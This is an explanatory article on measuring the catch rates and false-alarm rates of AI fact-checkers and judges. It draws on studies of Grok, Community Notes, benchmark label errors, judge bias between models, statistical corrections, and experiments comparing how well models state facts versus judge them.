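This agreement looks much higher than the 52.6% in Renault and colleagues' study, partly because it excludes posts that Grok rated as mixed. If we treat Perplexity's judgements as correct, Grok's catch rate is about 83% and its false-alarm rate about 18%. These are rough estimates, since Perplexity also makes mistakes and Grok may make some of the same ones.

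About 80% of Grok's "false" verdicts would then be right, but only because nearly half the posts were false. People usually tag Grok under posts they already doubt. With the same two rates, only about 8% of its "false" verdicts would be right in a text where 2% of claims are false.

Grok also gives users little help in checking its answers. In the same collection, only 30.4% of them named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, and about a tenth offered no evidence.

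Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers write and rate corrections, is a poor source of reference verdicts. Only 3.3% of the posts that Wack and Warren studied had a displayed note, and 84.4% had no note at all. *Asking Grok* (2026) also found little overlap between Community Notes and 69,157 posts on which users had prompted Grok. X doesn't display notes that confirm a post is accurate, so displayed notes can help estimate how many misleading posts a bot catches, but not how often it wrongly rejects true ones.

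### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems write Community Notes. Indicator reports that the AI-written share of notes rated helpful rose from an average of 11% in December to about 18% in early January.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built one of these systems and ran it for three months. It searched the web and X, decided whether there was enough evidence for a note, and wrote one if there was. It published 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using about 108,000 ratings from volunteers.

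X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. But X let the AI system write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes often arrived later and received fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. Politically central raters favoured the AI notes by about 10 percentage points. When Li and Bakker kept only volunteers who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still had a higher average helpfulness score, 0.21 against 0.18.

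The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content and did better on topics such as health, which have established sources to cite. Raters tended to see them as more neutral and better sourced than the human notes. However, Li and Bakker measured whether people found the notes helpful, not whether the notes were accurate, and a polite note with good links can still be wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't give a catch rate or a false-alarm rate.

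### When a model repeats a falsehood

Some of a model's false answers repeat falsehoods from other sources. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (June 2025) reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had found ten leading chatbots prone to repeating falsehoods, including Russian disinformation. Such an answer could count as an invented error, because the model produced a false statement, or as a missed error, because it repeated an existing falsehood instead of rejecting it.

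Counting accepted false claims as inventions can make the comparison circular. Suppose evaluators show a model 100 false claims and it accepts 20 of them, so its catch rate is 80%. If each answer contains one claim and the evaluators also count every acceptance as an invention, its invention rate has to be 20%, because both rates are based on the same 20 failures.

Under the narrow definition, an error is invented only if the model added it. A falsehood that was already in the question or in a page the model read counts as a missed catch. To tell the two apart, evaluators need to save the pages the model retrieved as well as its answer.

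Full Fact's trial shows why testers need to divide answers into separate claims. When asked about a video of a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT replied that it showed a fire on a named street in Tel Aviv and that an Israeli outlet had first posted it in October 2024. If a post had already placed the fire in Tel Aviv, ChatGPT failed to catch that error and repeated it. It invented the street and the date unless it found them in a source.

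From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models neutrally phrased questions just before the charity published each fact-check, and again afterwards. The first round is a better test of judgement than the PolitiFact experiment, because the models couldn't find Full Fact's verdict. The second mostly tests whether a model finds and uses the published verdict.

Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months, 33 of them before publication and six afterwards. Some of the 39 cover several models, so the number of false answers was higher. The charity doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the count can't be turned into an error rate. Most of the errors concerned images and videos. After the fact-check of an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window appeared, every model that had first called the picture real corrected itself.

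Correcting one error didn't always make the whole answer more accurate. Grok at first wrongly claimed that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped this claim but then claimed that Mamdani wasn't the mayor.

Google objected that the trial used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that its own website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. OpenAI raised a similar objection to the channel and added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. These objections limit what the trial shows about the apps most people use. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, so its models may have had published fact-checks to draw on.

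Other studies found that Grok had problems checking news from war zones. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), which covers a later conflict in the Middle East, reports that Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly, citing professional fact-checkers.

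### What verdicts do to readers

A correct verdict is useful only if it helps people form more accurate beliefs. Before their PolitiFact study, DeVerna and the same three co-authors tested whether verdicts do this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), which PNAS published in 2024. The randomised experiment involved 2,159 people, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*.

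The model was good at identifying false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't necessarily make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. According to the paper's statement of significance, reproduced by Complexity Digest, people believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false, and believed dubious headlines more when the model said it was unsure. The second result complicates the case for having models abstain, because some readers may take "I can't tell" as a sign that a claim could well be true.

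The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT, and a newer model might make fewer of these mistakes. In a later experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks from language models did change how accurate people's beliefs were, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. This wasn't a direct replication, so the results may differ because of the study design as well as the models.

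False alarms may be especially harmful because people already tend to be too sceptical. Wack and Warren cite an analysis of 67 experimental articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news. About one in ten of Grok's clear verdicts wrongly labels a true post as false, according to the rough estimate based on Perplexity's judgements.

Readers also respond to the source of a verdict. In Renault and colleagues' experiment, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them, but showed no such split over Perplexity's.

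## Checking the checker

Catch rates and invention rates both depend on reference verdicts about which claims are false. When real errors are rare, a few wrong verdicts can distort both rates badly. Suppose a text makes 1,000 claims, 20 of them false, and the reviewers find all 20 but also mark 2% of the true claims as false. Their list contains about 40 "errors", only half of them real. A perfect checker would flag only the 20 real ones, so its catch rate would appear to be about 50%. If a model had written the text, it would appear to have invented about twice as many errors as it did.

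### Wrong labels in fact-checking tests

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines the labels that researchers use to score checkers. Its 1,749 examples come from 14 public benchmarks, and each pairs a statement with a document and a label for whether the document supports the statement.

Checking one example by hand took about four minutes, so the researchers used language models to pick out suspicious labels. Four models gave a verdict and reasons for every example, and in 40% of cases at least one model disagreed with the label. GPT-4o mini then graded the models' reasoning for completeness, logic and faithfulness, which narrowed the set to 344 examples. Two of the researchers examined each one and found that the label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous.

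Wrong labels made up 6.7% of the collection and ambiguous examples 9.1%. One ambiguous example depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Others depended on whether a rounded figure counts as matching an exact one. Two of the best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3% of the clear examples but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

Most of the wrong labels marked a supported statement as unsupported, judging by how the totals changed after correction. In a test of error-catching, a checker that correctly accepted such a statement would be scored as having missed an error.

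After the corrections, MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second to fifth of nine. Its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but o1's rose from 72.7 to 85.4. MiniCheck's fall may partly reflect the method, which could find a wrong label only if one of the four large models disagreed with it. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but other large models may make the same mistakes and so still be marked correct for matching wrong labels that the method missed.

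Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the original benchmarks. They had filtered out about 42% of the examples because the statements were ambiguous or impossible to verify, so the original benchmarks are probably more ambiguous than their sample.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *DeepFact* when they tested their own checker on older benchmarks. After they reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the labels, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. However, reviewing only disagreements can only raise a checker's score, because nobody reviews the cases where the checker and the label are wrong in the same way, and those still count as correct.

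### The Nobel Prize sentence

Professional fact-checkers also make mistakes, and Caulfield found an example. In November 2025 PolitiFact reviewed Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-powered alternative to Wikipedia. In *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, Tuquero (2025) reported that many articles were near copies of Wikipedia's and that the added material was often unsupported. Her original examples included the sentence "Physics is traditionally the first award presented in the Nobel Prize ceremony." PolitiFact thought this was wrong because the prize for medicine had come first in recent years.

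Caulfield wanted to use the sentence to teach students about AI errors, so he tried to find out what kind of error it was. He gave the sentence to Deep Background, running on a paid version of Claude. The answer was that Grokipedia was right, and it included a link to the programme of the 2024 ceremony.

A second round turned up a likely source of the confusion. The institutions that award the prizes announce medicine first, on a Monday, and physics the next day. At the ceremony, physics comes first, following the order in Alfred Nobel's will. Caulfield ran a third round on PolitiFact's version of the claim, then checked a video of the ceremony himself. PolitiFact confirmed the order with Nobel Foundation staff, and on 5 December removed the example and published a correction.

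An evaluator who relied on PolitiFact's original article would have counted the true sentence as an error invented by Grokipedia, and would have concluded that any checker that accepted the sentence had missed an error.

Deep Background got the verdict right, but Caulfield doubts part of its explanation, which suggested that each institution announces its prizes on its own schedule. The correction also doesn't show that Grokipedia is reliable. Tuquero also found that Grokipedia dated the death of the singer Feist's father to May 2021 but cited an article from 2017, when he was still alive. Caulfield's discovery shows that a careful outlet can publish a wrong verdict, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

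### Crowd workers and experts

Evaluators who need thousands of verdicts usually get them from a language model. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced an influential early system, SAFE, in 2024. It splits a long answer into individual facts, searches Google for each one and checks whether the results support it. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE matched human raters' verdicts on 72% of about 16,000 facts and cost about a twentieth as much as the raters. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76.

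The paper called this performance superhuman. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry's claims, objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, not better than a real fact-checker.

The figures support his objection. If the sample of disagreements was typical, the human raters were wrong on at least 21% of the facts and SAFE on at least 7%. Both may have been wrong more often, because they could have made the same mistake on some of the 72% where they agreed. SAFE was clearly better than these raters, but that is weak evidence of how it would do against experts.

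Huang and colleagues measured how well experts check harder material. They recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports written by AI systems. Each specialist worked on topics in which they had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the others in the test set. Of these, 120 contained planted errors and 23 were true.

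Without AI assistance, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Most of these claims were false, so this figure mainly reflects how well the specialists caught planted errors. Their catch rate was between 53%, if they accepted all 23 true claims, and 73%, if they rejected all 23.

The specialists did much better when they audited AI verdicts. When an AI agent disagreed with the existing label, they compared the agent's evidence with the reasons for the label and chose the stronger case. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after they audited a first agent, and to 90.9% after two more.

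In the first audit, the specialists had been wrong on 56 of the hidden claims. The agent was right about 40 of these, and the specialists changed their verdict on 32 of those 40. The agent was also wrong on the other 16, and the specialists corrected none of them. On another 23 claims, the specialist was right and the agent was wrong. The specialists kept their verdict on 19 of these and switched to the agent's wrong verdict on four.

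### How much a judge can change the result

Huang and colleagues used the audited labels to score several automated judges, all running on GPT-4.1, on 621 claims. SAFE agreed with the labels only 55.9% of the time. The table shows some of their results as rates at which the judges rejected claims. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Judge | True claims wrongly rejected | False claims rejected | All claims rejected |
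|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 59% | about 80% | about 67% |
| GPT-Researcher | 1% | about 22% | about 9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 12% | about 75% | about 36% |

About 40% of the claims were false or unsupported, including the planted errors. An evaluator using SAFE would have reported an error rate of about 67%, while one using GPT-Researcher would have reported about 9%. SAFE relies on short extracts from search results, and it often rejected a claim because it couldn't find evidence for it. GPT-Researcher, a tool for writing research reports that Huang and colleagues adapted to check claims, often accepted sources that were only loosely related.

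DeepFact-Eval, the paper's own system, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about the details. It came closest to the right total, but the comparison favours it. Two of the three agents whose verdicts the specialists audited were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so its evidence helped shape the labels.

SAFE did much better on easier facts. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three people with full web access checked 786 facts from generated biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.5% of them, compared with 70.0% for FActScore, an older method that checks each fact against a single Wikipedia page. In one example, FActScore rejected a true statement about who directed a film because the information was on the film's page and not the actor's.

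Zhao and colleagues' own judge, BAFE, checks Wikipedia first and searches the web only if it finds no support there. Its verdicts matched people's on 89.3% of the test facts. When they used it to grade GPT-4o's biographies, it found errors in 5.5% of the facts in biographies of about 100 words and 9.5% in those of about 500 words. Both percentages are uncertain because they are smaller than the judge's 10.7% rate of disagreement with people. Longer biographies may well still contain a larger share of errors, since the same judge graded all of them.

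Judges can do very well when each question is narrow. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) grades the answers of AI search agents through many small yes-or-no checks. A human evaluator repeated 720 of them, and an experienced developer of these judges reviewed the disagreements. The human was wrong in 27 of the disagreements and the judge in only seven. The developer reviewed only the disagreements, so any mistakes the evaluator and the judge shared would have gone unnoticed.

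Agreement rates also don't show which kinds of mistakes a judge makes more often. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini judged whether models had declined to answer questions that had no answer. It agreed with a human on 84 of 100 responses. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge recorded an abstention where the human saw an attempt to answer. Mistakes of that kind would cause a count of invented errors to miss some false answers.

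A newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was too strict. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) used it to decide whether an AI assistant's answers met a list of criteria, which is a different task from checking facts. Its pass-or-fail decisions matched those based on human judgements 88.9% of the time, slightly more often than the human annotators agreed with one another. It gave a lower average score than they did, but ranked the three systems in the same order. A consistently strict judge may therefore be good enough to rank models by how often they invent errors. Comparing how often models invent errors with how often they catch them is harder, because it depends on the actual size of each rate.

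### Mistakes that judges and writers share

A judge will miss an invented error if it has learned the same falsehood as the model that wrote it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. One of its datasets contains the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time.

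Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, grading the others against its answers. This made models less accurate than the judge look better than they were, and more accurate ones look worse.

For example, suppose a judge would get 80 of 100 questions right and a writer gets 70 right. Both get 15 of the same questions wrong, and on 60% of those, or nine, they give the same wrong answer. The judge marks these nine as correct. It also marks five of the writer's correct answers as wrong, because it would get those questions wrong. The writer's apparent score is 70 + 9 − 5 = 74, which is four too high. If the writer instead got 95 right, and both got three of the same questions wrong, the judge would reject 17 correct answers and accept about two wrong ones, giving a score of about 80.

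The judges often overrated models from their own company in particular. Using a judge from a different company, a common remedy, helps only a little in this dataset. After accounting for accuracy, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more. The more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes matched. Better judges may therefore make fewer mistakes overall but share more of the remaining ones with the models they judge.

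Searching for evidence can reduce this bias. *SAGE* (2025) had the early model GPT-3.5 judge its own answers to a set of questions. It rated its accuracy at 81% without search and 64% with search. The second figure is close to the 63% score from comparing the words of its answers with the reference answers. Kim and colleagues' judges had no search, so their results may exaggerate the problem for judges that read evidence. But search can't help if the judge and the writer rely on the same mistaken web page.

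Shared mistakes can make a model look better on both measures. Its measured invention rate will be too low if the judge accepts some of its false claims. Its measured catch rate will be too high if evaluators used similar models to compile the list of errors, because the list will omit errors that all of these models miss.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the total. The method comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

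The correction uses the judge's catch rate and its specificity, which is the share of true claims it accepts, or 1 minus its false-alarm rate. The flagged share is the share of all claims that the judge calls false. It consists of the false claims the judge catches and the true claims it wrongly rejects:

$$\text{flagged share}=\text{catch rate}\times\text{true error share}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{true error share})$$

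Solving this for the true error share gives

$$\text{true error share}=\frac{\text{flagged share}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{catch rate}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Suppose a judge flags 8% of a model's claims, with a catch rate of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The true error share is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4.0%. Out of 1,000 claims, 40 are false and the judge catches 32 of them. It also wrongly flags 48 of the 960 true claims, for a total of 80 flagged claims.

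If the specificity, the share of true claims the judge accepts, is 97% instead of 95%, the estimated true error share rises from 4.0% to 6.5%. The catch rate matters much less here. Raising it from 80% to 90%, with specificity at 95%, lowers the estimate only from 4.0% to 3.5%.

When a judge flags very few claims, we need to know its specificity precisely. OpenAI's judge found about 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims to be incorrect. If it wrongly flagged 0.8% of true claims, the formula would put the actual share of errors at zero. A slightly higher false-alarm rate would give a negative share, which would mean that the assumed rates don't fit the data.

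The correction works even if the set used to test the judge has a very different proportion of false claims from the set being checked. Lee and colleagues emphasise this advantage because researchers often test judges on sets with many errors. But the correction assumes that the judge's catch rate and specificity are the same on both sets, and they may be lower on harder material.

Suppose researchers test a judge on simple biographies and find a catch rate of 80% and a specificity of 95%. They then use it on specialist reports, where its catch rate is 60% and its specificity 90%. If 5% of the claims in the reports are false, the judge flags 12.5% of all claims. Correcting this figure with the rates from the biographies gives an estimate that 10% of the claims are false, twice the true share. SAFE's results on biographies and research reports suggest that differences this large are realistic.

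A judge's reliability can also depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to the same biology questions. The judge's score was the share of right answers it accepted plus the share of wrong answers it rejected, minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. It scored 0.382 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.094 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, and the lower score may be no better than guessing.

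That number, 0.094, is also the denominator of the correction formula, so any inaccuracy in the numerator becomes more than ten times as large. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using a single set of rates for both models made the more accurate model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

### What a human-labelled sample adds

Researchers can have people label a random sample of the claims under study, which avoids borrowing rates from other material. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to estimate a judge's two rates from such a sample. Fiedler recommends doing this separately for each model being compared.

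The human-labeled sample may need to be large. If people label 500 claims to correct the judge that flags 8% of claims, and they find 20 false and 480 true, the corrected estimate is 4.0%. Its margin of error, by Lee and colleagues' formula, is about 2.7 percentage points, even if the judge has checked an unlimited number of claims. Counting the false claims in the sample would also give 4.0%, but with a margin of about 1.7 points. When errors are this rare, the correction can therefore be less precise than the human labels alone.

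Lee and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. For the same number of human labels, the labels alone gave more precise results than the correction did with any of the judges. The correction works best when the judge is very good and about half the answers are wrong.

Another method, PPI++, starts with the share of errors that people found in the sample, then adjusts it for the difference between the shares of claims the judge flagged in the sample and in the full collection. For example, if the judge flagged 7% of the sample but 8% of the full collection, the sample probably contained slightly too few errors. In the example with 500 labels, PPI++ would reduce the margin to about 1.4 points. Fiedler found that it performed better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when judges were poor.

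All of this assumes that the human labels are correct, which is doubtful for difficult claims, since the specialists scored 60.8%. Researchers can test the labellers as Huang and colleagues did, by hiding claims with known answers among the others. The results give the labellers' catch rate and specificity, which researchers can put into the same formula to correct for the labellers' mistakes, if the hidden claims are as hard as the rest.

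## Comparing both abilities on the same facts

If the claim is about ability, a direct test has to make a model both state and judge the same facts. Few studies come close to this, and the results of those that do depend heavily on what the model could look up and how much credit it got for guessing.

### A poor writer that checked well

Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, had four models write about subjects from Wikipedia and then used two of them, along with ChatGPT, as checkers. The four were GPT-3.5, two sizes of LLaMA, and the much smaller FLAN-T5. The models completed a sentence from its first two words or word fragments in one task, and wrote five sentences about a named subject in the other. Three crowd workers checked each sentence against Wikipedia.

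The best-known result is that GPT-3.5 produced factual outputs less than 25% of the time. That figure is for whole paragraphs, which counted as factual only if every sentence was, and 5 of GPT-3.5's 22 paragraphs passed. Of the sentences in those paragraphs, 37.4% were factual, 37.4% were false, and the workers found no evidence either way for the rest. When GPT-3.5 only had to complete a sentence, 89.8% of its outputs were factual, but the subjects in that task were far better known, appearing about 335 times as often in a large collection of web text.

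FLAN-T5 was the worst of the four models at writing factual text but the best overall at checking it. None of its 25 paragraphs was wholly factual, and only 10.2% of their sentences were factual. Its published precision and recall imply that, when checking sentences from all four models' paragraphs, it accepted about 72% of the factual ones and rejected about 92% of the others. ChatGPT accepted 90% of the factual ones but rejected only about 68% of the others.

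The writers had no sources to consult, but each checker in these tests received ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Guan and colleagues also varied the evidence in tests on 1,000 short claims about Wikipedia subjects, roughly half of them true. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Evidence given to the checker | FLAN-T5 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Ten retrieved passages | 93.8 | 92.8 |
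| Only the passage that settles the claim | 93.3 | 94.4 |
| Ten random passages | 64.8 | 61.5 |
| One made-up sentence supporting the wrong verdict | 9.4 | 24.0 |

Without evidence, FLAN-T5 did worse than ChatGPT. Its success as a checker came mainly from comparing a statement with a passage, which takes much less knowledge than writing about the subject from memory. It also treated almost anything in the passage as true. The study shows that a model with sources can check facts that it can't state without them. It doesn't show whether judging is easier than stating when the model has no sources for either.

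### Facts that no model had seen

Davidson and colleagues removed that difference. They also wanted to know how training produces the generation-verification gap, which is hard to study with real facts because few people outside the AI companies know what text a model was trained on. So they invented 150 facts about subjects such as politics, medicine and religion. One is that a drug named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari.

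The researchers wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight open models on them, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families. The training text contained only these sentences, not the test questions. After each pass through the text, they asked the models to state the facts and to judge whether statements about them were true.

Every model learned to judge the facts before it could state them. Guessing raises judging scores, but it doesn't explain the whole lead, because models sometimes judged well above chance when they could state almost none of the facts. The two abilities usually converged with more training, though the smallest Phi model had a gap between them throughout.

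Some of the judging was fairly easy. To test whether models would reject false statements, the researchers replaced the invented disease with a real one and asked, for example, whether the invented drug Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model can reject that using information it already has about malaria. Keeping the invented disease and replacing the drug with another invented one would have been a harder test.

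Next, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. That final level was higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts, a pattern that guessing alone would not produce.

In the third experiment, the researchers rewrote the training sentences with new answers, such as a different cure for the same disease, and continued training. The models gave the new answer when asked to state the fact, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. A model in this state could write a correct, current article and still judge an outdated one correct.

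Accepting both answers is not always a mistake, because a disease can have two cures and nothing in the training text indicated that the old one had stopped working. A test with the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American song chart, avoids this problem because only one song can hold a given rank in a given week. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models were worse at rejecting a wrong song if it had held the same rank in a nearby week. The effect was strongest for songs from the weeks immediately before and after, and faded for songs five weeks away.

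### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues also tested the commercial models on real facts from 2002 to 2024. They chose three kinds that the web covers to very different extents: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. The models had to state each fact, accept the true version and reject an altered one. To create the altered versions, the researchers changed index values by up to 2%, changed basketball scores by 1 to 10 points, or replaced two of a draw's five main numbers.

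The results followed the same order as with the invented facts. For the most obscure facts, models could neither state nor judge the answer. With somewhat more coverage, they could judge it but often not state it, and for well-covered facts they could do both. Models could do both for earlier years of the index than of basketball, and they never fully managed both for the lottery.

Longer reasoning hardly changed how many facts the models could state, but it made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept statements, whether true or false. When reasoning effort rose from low to medium, GPT 5.4 accepted 90% of true statements, up from 82%, and rejected 61% of false ones, down from 64%.

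Some verdicts had little to do with memory. When asked about a lottery draw from August 2002, a Gemini model wrote that it had no access to a database of past numbers, but it accepted the numbers given because statements in prompts like this one are often accurate. In another case, Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to treat the prompt as a possible hallucination test. Both are guesses about the person asking, and they could fail badly on a text with a different share of errors.

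A model may decline to answer when it can't state a fact, so its invention rate can be lower than the share of facts it can't state. The GPT 5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined more often on the topics where they were weakest. Gemini 3 Flash never declined, so it stated the right answer 62% of the time and invented a wrong one the other 38%. As a checker, it had a catch rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 11%. As checkers, all the models always gave a verdict, even on lottery draws they knew nothing about.

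### A dispute over a score

In an example from Davidson and colleagues, Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a 2013 NBA game, and Alice is right. As described earlier, GPT 5.4 accepts 80% of true scores for these games and rejects 88% of false ones. If Alice and Bob each ask it to check their own score, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Rejects Bob's score (88%) | Accepts Bob's score (12%) |
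|---|---|---|
| Accepts Alice's score (80%) | Alice wins: 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4% | Both accepted: 0.80 × 0.12 = 9.6% |
| Rejects Alice's score (20%) | Neither accepted: 0.20 × 0.88 = 17.6% | Bob wins: 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% |

Multiplying the rates assumes that accepting Alice's score makes GPT 5.4 neither more nor less likely to accept Bob's, which is doubtful. If the model recalls a game well, it will probably judge both scores correctly. If it tends to say yes about games it barely recalls, it will accept both scores more often than the table suggests.

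Without the assumption, Alice could win anywhere from 68% to 80% of the time, and Bob from 0% to 12%. Her lead over him would still be exactly 68 percentage points, because GPT 5.4 accepts her score in 80% of cases and his in 12%, and the cases where it accepts both cancel out.

This lead equals the score of 68 that these verdicts earned earlier after the correction for guessing. A model that answered at random would accept Alice's and Bob's scores equally often, giving a lead of zero. In general,

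$$\text{corrected score}=\text{share of true claims accepted}+\text{share of false claims rejected}-1$$

which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

Suppose Alice and Bob instead ask GPT 5.4 what the score was. It gives Alice's answer 50% of the time, and a wrong answer will rarely match Bob's, so her lead is about 50 points. The difference between the two leads is the 18-point advantage found earlier. Each rate has a margin of error of 5 to 7 points. If the errors are independent, the margin on the 18-point advantage is roughly 10 points, so the advantage is probably real but could be small.

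Alice and Bob might also consult different models. On basketball, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false score in 17.2% of cases, more than twice the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. This is another sign that models from different companies share mistakes.

### The lead after correcting for guessing

The 2013 games come from the middle stage, where judging should have the greatest advantage. The next table applies the same correction to the averages that Davidson and colleagues report across all three topics at low reasoning effort. Figures are percentages or percentage points, and rounding could change the last column by one or two points.

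| Model | States the right answer | Balanced accuracy as a judge | Judging, corrected | Lead before correction | Lead after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 73 | 46 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | 63 | 26 | 33 | −4 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0 | 39 | −22 | 39 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 66 | 18 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 64 | 20 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 34 | 31 | −2 |

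The correction removes nearly all of the lead. At medium reasoning effort, GPT 5.4 and the two larger Gemini models still lead by about 4 to 6 points, far less than the uncorrected gaps of 20 to 30.

Correcting for guessing also reverses the apparent effect of model size. Davidson and colleagues report that the uncorrected gap widens in smaller models, which are often made by distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one). As a model gets worse, its score for stating facts can fall to 0, but its balanced accuracy normally stops falling near 50, so the gap grows. GPT 5.4 nano has the widest uncorrected gap of the six models even though its verdicts were worse than guessing. Davidson and colleagues don't apply their own correction, described earlier, to these gaps. When half the statements are false, that correction gives a perfect judge a score of only 50, so the corrected score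 needs doubling before being compared with the share of right answers.

The corrected figures also have a weakness, because the correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, when models often have partial knowledge. A model that remembers only that the home team won easily can't state the score, but it can reject a score in which the visitors won. How much this helps depends on how far the false answer is from the truth. Some of the altered index values differed from the real ones by a fraction of a per cent, and a vague memory would not expose those. Judging would have had a larger lead if the errors had been more obvious, so a lead of one point depends as much on the researchers' choice of false answers as on the models.

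The topics also matter, because all three consist almost entirely of numbers. Guan and colleagues found that checkers did worse on statements involving numbers than on those about people or buildings, and often rejected true ones. The gap between the two abilities could be larger for names or places.

### Recognition, recall and the limits of prediction

Psychologists have long distinguished recognition from recall. Most people find it easier to pick a name from a list than to produce it unprompted. Davidson and colleagues expect something similar in language models, because judging a claim only requires choosing between "true" and "false", whereas answering a question requires producing the right sequence of words out of a huge number of possibilities. A weak memory of a fact may be enough to judge a claim but not to answer a question.

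*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this idea for base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further to be chatbots. It extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which did not cover prompts or the answer "I don't know".

The theorem uses an imaginary test called "Is-It-Valid". Half the items are valid outputs, drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and half are errors, drawn at random from all the plausible ones. Nobody asks the model for a verdict. The test counts an output as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If |*V*| is the number of valid outputs and the training text contains no errors, then

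$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err with the subscript "iiv" is the share of test items it misclassifies. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted outputs and their share of the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard training keeps *δ* small. When the model answers prompts, |*V*| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, and |*E*| the smallest number of wrong ones.

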